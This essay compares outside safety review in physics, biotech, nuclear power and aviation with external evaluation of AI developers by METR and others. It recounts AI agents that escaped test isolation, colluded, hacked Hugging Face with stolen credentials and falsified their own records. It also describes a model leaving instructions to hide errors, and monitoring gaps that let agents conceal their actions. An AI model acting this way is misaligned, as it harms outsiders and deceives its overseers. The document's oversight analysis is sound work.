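Before its Cassini probe carried 33 kilograms of plutonium past the Earth in August 1999, NASA put the chance of an accident from software errors at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely, but the estimate became embarrassing within weeks, when NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

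Additional arguments help if they do not share a weakness, just as additional reviewers help if they do not all rely on the same briefing. The LHC report met this condition fairly well, because its argument about dense stars was meant to hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who were not on the original panels, identified one of the reviews' worst flaws in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because even if such disasters were common in the universe, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped. Their own method, which used the ages of planets, put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the colliders were safe still held. The two colliders' safe operation since then is little evidence that the original reviews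 were sound, because even a 1 in 10,000 risk would almost certainly not have led to disaster.

Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, wanted a "blue team" to assess the risk objectively and a "red team" to try to prove the experiment dangerous. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* took a red team's approach, but the laboratory had not assigned a red team. Paying a few physicists to attack the safety case would have cost very little compared with building a collider.

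### Genetic engineering and its funder

Biologists were quicker than the physicists to warn about their own work. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in 1976. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, at first made up almost entirely of scientists, advised on the rules and on difficult cases. NIH was also the main sponsor of the research it reviewed.

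In December 1978 the government revised the guidelines and enlarged the committee to 25 members, about a third of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Research institutions already needed biosafety committees, and each committee now had to include at least two people with no other connection to the institution. NIH also had to publish major proposals for comment before acting on them.

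The same revision relaxed many of the safety requirements, and NIH relaxed more of them in the following years, so it is hard to tell what the outsiders changed. They were a minority, and the director of NIH still made the final decision. The biologists may have been right that most of the work was less dangerous than they had feared. The new members could at least make the committee explain itself in public, which the physicists at Brookhaven never had to do.

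NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH cut off some of his grants. Private companies without NIH money didn't face this penalty, though many promised to follow the guidelines.

The enlarged committee did not settle every question well. In 1983 NIH approved the outdoor release of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and a federal judge blocked the experiment in 1984. An appeals court agreed the next year that NIH had not properly considered the effects on the environment, though it did not find the bacteria dangerous. Researchers carried out field tests in 1987 without apparent harm.

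### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All the companies that run American nuclear plants belong to it.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers and managers from other companies to each plant for a long inspection. The team watches the operators at work and looks for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the grade, but it tells the company's chief executive, who also learns how the plant compares with others. A poor grade can also raise the company's insurance premiums, because the insurer that the utilities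 jointly own considers INPO's assessments when setting them.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how much INPO needed that backing. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its case with the owner's board and other utilities, and the company's two top executives left.

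Automatic emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had strong commercial reasons to keep their reactors running.

Executives are frank with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because its reviews are confidential, but that confidentiality also prevents the public from judging INPO's work. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence. Both bodies also missed a serious hazard at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid before workers found the hole in 2002. The NRC had let the owner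 postpone an inspection, and the NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers do part of its certification work. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could approve designs or test results on the FAA's behalf. These employees still depended on Boeing for their jobs, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them.

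Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee's Democratic staff reported that Boeing had withheld important facts about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

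The investigators also found commercial pressure. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so a frank account of MCAS could have cost the company a lot of money. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's engineers in Boeing's favour.

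Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it and give them direct access to FAA advisers. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems, and the law penalises managers who interfere with the authorised staff. These changes help an honest employee speak up, but Boeing still pays that employee. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the same law reported that Boeing employees still doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

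### Why nuclear peer review seems to have worked better

INPO's visiting inspectors work for INPO or for a utility other than the one under review, while Boeing's representatives reviewed their own employer's product. Calling both systems "industry self-regulation" hides Boeing's more direct conflict of interest. However, the contrast between the two systems relies heavily on evidence from one aircraft. American airlines had no major fatal crash from 2009 until January 2025, while the FAA delegated much of its certification work, so delegation does not always lead to disaster.

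Shared liability, a popular explanation for INPO's success, may have kept companies committed after Three Mile Island frightened them, but it had not led them to set up anything like INPO before the accident. Congress passed the law in 1975, four years earlier, requiring every reactor operator to help pay if the damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the plant's own insurance. Another meltdown could also turn the public against all nuclear operators, whereas Airbus may gain customers when a Boeing aircraft crashes. Shared liability also gives an industry a common reason to keep bad news private.

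The regulator's power to close plants mattered at Peach Bottom. It explains less about the difference between the industries, because the FAA could also ground an aircraft or refuse to certify it. After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis suggested that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The power to stop an activity is much less useful to a regulator that relies on the company to explain the danger and is reluctant to act on what it learns.

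Commercial rivalry may be a better explanation. Boeing was racing to answer a new Airbus model, while most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies and could share their methods without losing customers. But competition does not always harm safety. Several states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, and in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found no evidence that safety got worse at plants sold to new owners during these reforms. An Airbus engineer inspecting Boeing would still learn far more that could win customers than an inspector from a rival power company would, because electricity from one plant is much the same as electricity from another.

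Access to information and a separate employer together explain the two records better than either does alone. Boeing's representatives had more information than any visiting inspector, but what they knew did not reach people outside Boeing who could act on it. INPO's teams see less, but they report their findings to an organisation that the plant's managers do not control.

Nuclear inspectors also get more practice than the regulators who certify aircraft. They return to the same plants every couple of years and learn from frequent small faults where their earlier judgements were wrong. Regulators had to certify the 737 MAX only once before it carried passengers, and the error in its design appeared only when a sensor failed in flight.

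AI developers resemble the utilities because a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all, and they train and test models often enough for reviewers to learn from experience. Their rivalry and secrecy are closer to Boeing's. A competitor's engineer would be well placed to spot a dangerous shortcut in a training run, but would also see the methods the developer most wants to hide. A review organisation with permanent staff could reduce that problem, but it would lack the current working knowledge that INPO gets by borrowing people from other plants.

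## What outside reviewers of AI developers have examined and found

Outside reviewers of frontier AI have about three years of experience to learn from, compared with decades of repeat visits for nuclear inspectors. Most of the public record on AI reviews comes from one organisation, METR. Developers decide whether to give METR access, so the record mainly covers companies that were willing to take part, and nobody has compared them with similar companies that had no outside review. The record shows what reviewers saw, what they objected to and what the developer did next, but it is weak evidence that a review caused any particular change.

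### The first evaluations

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In early 2023, the team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI supplied several early versions but not the final one, which could handle longer texts. It also did not let the team fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the team would need to test the final version, with fine-tuning, to judge the model's dangerous capabilities reliably.

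The team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. METR later denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which it had tested in the same period, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. It had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release.

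Even this limited access seems to have lapsed. A critic complained in 2024 that developers barely used outside evaluators and that METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. METR's own list of model evaluations has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. By September 2026 the list had 15 entries, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download, so METR could test them without the companies' help.

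### Who funds METR

METR relies on donations. In October 2024 it announced support through the Audacious Project, which raises money from philanthropists. In late 2025, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), it was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. To judge how independent this money is, outsiders would need to know who gave it and whether the donors own shares in AI companies.

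METR is not paid for its reviews, but it accepts free computing credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It used about $400,000 worth in six days while investigating the Hugging Face attack.

METR also advises developers on their safety policies, according to its *Featured Research*. It may therefore review a risk report written under a policy it helped shape. This overlap is understandable because few people have the knowledge to do either job, but a reviewer may be slow to notice faults in an approach it recommended.

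Developers have a legitimate security reason to limit the information METR can take away. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier that year and later probed its systems. METR believed they had not accessed any sensitive information.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025 METR has reviewed developers' arguments as well as their models. Anthropic's risk reports are an early form of safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk that the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it very low but not fully negligible.

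For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment and said it had received more access than in any earlier evaluation. The report and the review both came out on 28 October. METR's agreement alone could mean either that the argument was good or that METR was lenient.

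METR was more critical the following year. It again saw an unredacted report and other private material, this time on the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR reviewed both the 11 February version and the one it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but identified places where more analysis would help. METR expected the public version to be revised to resemble the March text, and it listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. METR's comments may have prompted the revisions, though Anthropic's staff could have found some of the same faults themselves.

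A sharper disagreement followed in May over Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR replied in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. This does not mean METR found the model dangerous, since a badly supported conclusion can still be true. But it is strong evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever a developer gives it.

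METR published two versions of this review as well, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The updated version still found the support inadequate, so the expected revisions had not fixed the main problem. METR recommended that readers use the original version, which assessed the argument as Anthropic first presented it. Publishing the original is a useful precaution, because a review of only the corrected text would not show readers how good the company's own reasoning had been.

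All these reviews came too late to affect the release of the models they examined. The 2025 report covered models already in use, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, before METR finished either of its reviews.

The next round of reviews was slow too. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, according to Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November. By then METR had also published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a role in governing the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

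### The Frontier Risk Report

A reviewer who responds to a developer's report is evaluating an argument the developer chose. METR instead wanted to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public report on the industry. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered February and March of that year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their AI agents.

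In the report, METR assessed whether agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said the companies had no editorial control.

Under this arrangement, a company cannot change an unwelcome finding but may still be able to withhold the facts that would convince readers of it. Combining four companies in one report can also make it harder to tell which of them has a problem, although that may be part of why competitors agreed to take part. xAI, which has also given METR access to its models, was not among the four.

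Separately, in October 2026 METR reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, as it had for Anthropic's in March.

### The Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The test's designers estimated that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally limit hacking.

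OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to leave messages on a shared internal system. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some coordinated the work of hundreds of others. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

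Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the hidden codes by a forbidden method, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked another company largely to learn how to defeat this check, which OpenAI had apparently never implemented.

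In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task. One agent called it malicious and declined to take part. The investigators searched for agents that tried to warn a human, but found only three to six that briefly considered it and none that sent a warning. At least 96 agents, about 7 per cent of those studied, falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The known falsifications were small tests, but more extensive ones would have been harder to detect.

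About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. A review limited to models awaiting release could have missed the internal model, which did most of the damage.

### How the investigation worked

OpenAI asked METR to investigate and agreed terms with it on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They received no payment apart from free computing credits. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days in all. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

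The day before the agreement, METR published its own proposal for investigating such incidents. It wanted investigators to trace the causes back to training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that a full investigation might take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

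OpenAI and METR agreed on a narrow review, limited to seven questions about what the agents had done and why. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how good the company's own investigation and remedies were. It also excluded earlier incidents in training and a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

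The reviewers could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data, and the quality of their findings depended heavily on how much OpenAI supplied.

| Visit | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 selected agent records, and the full set of messages late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
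| 5–6 August | The same records, with more time for the messages | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but most of the attack was missing from the records |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 records chosen by a simple search, some of which they already had | A nearly complete account, including the falsified records |

After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI took that option because collecting the rest would have taken substantial extra time. On the second visit, the investigators tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them, and then supplied the broader data. When the investigators' check was repeated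 on 100 messages of all kinds from that data, it identified a likely author for 99.

The investigation's most useful lesson for other reviewers is that measuring how much evidence is missing may help them obtain more of it. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, the public report would have been based on a minority of the evidence, and the investigators would not have known that agents had successfully falsified records. They had no legal power to demand more, but they had measured how much was missing, and OpenAI presumably wanted to avoid a report that disclosed the gap. The fuller account still depended on OpenAI's willingness to help.

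### Redactions and good relations

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 exact quotations to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used.

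The investigators stated at the start of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text noted. This tells readers something they could not judge for themselves, but they still have to trust the investigators, who hope to be invited back. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies. They wrote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

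This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access can affect a review even when the reviewer is not paid. The investigators deserve credit for volunteering it, which most reviewers in their position would probably not have done. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been different if METR had not needed OpenAI's cooperation again.

One of the investigators was more blunt in a personal essay than in the joint report. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The joint report thanked OpenAI's staff and praised the investigation as an excellent precedent. One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators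 to have the kind of access and editorial independence given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

OpenAI's account of the incident and the outside investigators' account both appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's had 37 pages and the investigators' 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so METR did not endorse OpenAI's version.

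### Using AI to read the evidence

The three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 agent records, many of which ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They could not have read all of this themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of notes. They checked selected passages but admitted that they often had to rely on the model's analysis.

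The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, and in another case invented differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code under an innocent label, the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

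Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had. Even an honest model might share blind spots with the agents it was reviewing. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, although the confidentiality terms might have made that difficult.

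These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack came from AI classification, but graphs of the agents' activity and their messages support the general scale. The account of the agents' motives is less well supported. The model classified 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as interested in the scoring system, and the investigators did not have time to check those classifications carefully.

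### What the tests cannot settle

METR's early evaluations mostly measured how difficult a task a model could complete. This works while the model still fails the hardest tasks. In late 2025, most of the tasks behind METR's main measure took human contractors eight hours or less, and frontier models could already complete many of them. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test gives a lower limit on its ability but no useful upper limit, so a reviewer can no longer call the model safe because it is too weak to do harm.

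METR has been building longer tasks, but they cost more to make, and new models may become able to complete them too. Evidence from ordinary work is even harder to interpret. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that effect, and a developer's own staff could be just as mistaken about how much AI speeds up their research.

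Reviewers therefore have to rely more on judgement to decide whether a company's safeguards are strong enough and whether its argument covers the ways a model might cause harm. Moore and colleagues found that auditors favoured their clients without meaning to on questions of this kind. Better access helps, but a reviewer with every document still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Reviewers also need records that the model has not altered, since otherwise even a reviewer with complete access could be reading false ones. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as they protect their most critical security systems.

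### Has a review ever stopped anything?

By late 2026 there was no documented case of a METR review stopping or delaying a training run or release. A developer may have postponed one after a warning without disclosing it. Some of the models released unchanged may have been safe enough to release, so those releases do not prove that the reviews were useless.

The documented effects of outside review are smaller. Anthropic revised its sabotage report while METR was reviewing it, and OpenAI supplied far more data after the Hugging Face investigators showed that most of the attack was missing from what it had provided. Other examples are OpenAI's follow-up on gpt-oss and the fixes that Brundage and colleagues credit to government testing. METR's president also gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack, so legislators did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

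OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models after the attack, probably because of the attack rather than the investigation into it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the slowdown was already under way when the findings appeared, and linked it to OpenAI's effort to strengthen its safeguards. The investigators had no mandate to assess those safeguards or to say when OpenAI should resume.

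METR's rejection of Anthropic's argument in May 2026 is a better test of a reviewer's influence because the two clearly and publicly disagreed about a model already in use. Anthropic was expected to revise its text but had no duty to restrict the model while the objection was unresolved.

Developers could make the effect of future reviews easier to measure. Before a review begins, a company could give the reviewer its planned release date, safeguards and limits on internal use. Afterwards, the reviewer could publish what had changed. Some changes would still have other causes, but outsiders could at least tell whether a review altered a decision or came after the company had made it.

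## The terms on which evaluators now work inside AI companies

Until autumn 2026, most outside reviewers of AI developers made short visits or worked from material that the developer sent them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, this was the first step in his plan to slow the improvement of AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same day to match Amodei's promise.

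Both companies announced agreements with evaluators within about two months. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to Amodei's promise. OpenAI's agreements improve on its earlier terms but give evaluators much less than Altman promised.

### What the companies wanted at first

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's older contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts treated evaluators' own results and the contract terms as OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator who found that an unreleased model was dangerous would have needed OpenAI's permission to warn the public. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators did publish under these terms.

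In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators on 5 October. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

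Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had begun to change by 8 October, several days before the story appeared.

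The fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR works with several competing developers. But a ban on working at two companies at once would limit external review, because so few organisations can do the work. METR's Frontier Risk Report was useful partly because the same evaluators had looked at four companies.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which has similar publication rights but adds employee-level access.

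Six METR staff now have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, but Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work separate from the rest of the organisation, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it.

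Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed, which makes unjustified redactions riskier for Anthropic.

METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating shows how much such redactions can still hide. At least eight of the study's 11 weeks must have come before the October announcement, so it may not fully reflect the new terms. Anthropic cut a lot from the study, and Clubic lists details of training and computing power among the facts Anthropic considers trade secrets. Readers would need some of those details to judge how quickly a company is improving its models. Even a narrowly defined category of redaction can therefore cover most of the evidence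 on a particular question.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has published a pilot review of the previous report. A right to approve publication is easier to defend for this subject than for others, because technical detail about these weapons could help an attacker.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio's position resembles that of the Gujarat auditors, whose future work depended on the plants they audited. The company under review will decide whether its reviewer gets better terms, though SecureBio may well report honestly and Anthropic may want it to. Anthropic could reduce the problem by setting the conditions for better terms before a review starts and basing them on factors such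 as the evaluator's security record.

The partnership with Accenture raises more doubts. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to test Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. When Anthropic announced this in September, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how Accenture meets the requirement not to depend on Anthropic, given its funding from Anthropic and their joint business group. A damaging report could hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt, and that loss might be much larger than the evaluation fee.

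Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. The company knows first-hand how a badly contained test can harm an outsider, though it also has a business interest in AI.

### OpenAI's summer pilot and its four agreements

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the computers OpenAI issued them stayed in the building.

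The evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

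On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developers' intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

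- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are worth testing because OpenAI has already found a worrying example. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, had started leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will publish one report on the incentives in training and another on the remaining claims, each listing the questions that Apollo could not assess. If all six researchers work full-time, they will have about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

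METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, although METR would not see a failure that occurred only in a smaller one. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring system again.

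In October METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions has. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

Transluce, a research group that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the team will judge how well those tests detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The review is short, but Apollo and METR can also use its results because both will see some of OpenAI's test data.

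Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he is right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm hired to help improve a model is poorly placed to tell the public whether that model is safe enough.

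### The terms compared

METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI are the easiest to compare because each puts six people inside the company and lets them publish their own conclusions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Access to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects staff; Apollo can suggest names |
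| Internal systems | Roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams | Relevant code, data, test results and models, but no internal Slack messages |
| What the company can keep from the evaluator | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Anything outside the scope, and material withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
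| What the evaluator can do about a redaction | Object to it publicly | Explain publicly how it affects the conclusions |

The most important difference is scope. METR can follow up an unexpected problem anywhere in Anthropic's systems, except in the excluded categories. Apollo would have to show that the problem was relevant to one of its four claims, or ask OpenAI to widen the scope.

OpenAI's protocols also include a procedure for resolving disputes. Under both agreements, though, an evaluator who loses an argument about a redaction can tell the public that something important is missing.

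Neither company has announced that evaluators can stop a training run. An evaluator who thought a run was dangerous could warn the staff and later publish the warning. OpenAI's protocols include responsible disclosure periods, a practice from computer security that gives a company time to fix a flaw before outsiders describe it. This delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but if the run itself were dangerous, it might be over before the public heard about it.

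### Can OpenAI withhold unfavourable evidence?

OpenAI cannot withhold evidence from Apollo, or ask Apollo to redact a finding, merely because the evidence or finding is unfavourable. It can still do either if it has a permitted reason.

Suppose Apollo found that OpenAI's training had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI could not ask Apollo to remove the finding just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to remove the confidential training records that proved it. Readers would then see the finding without some of the evidence, along with an explanation of how the redaction affected their ability to judge it.

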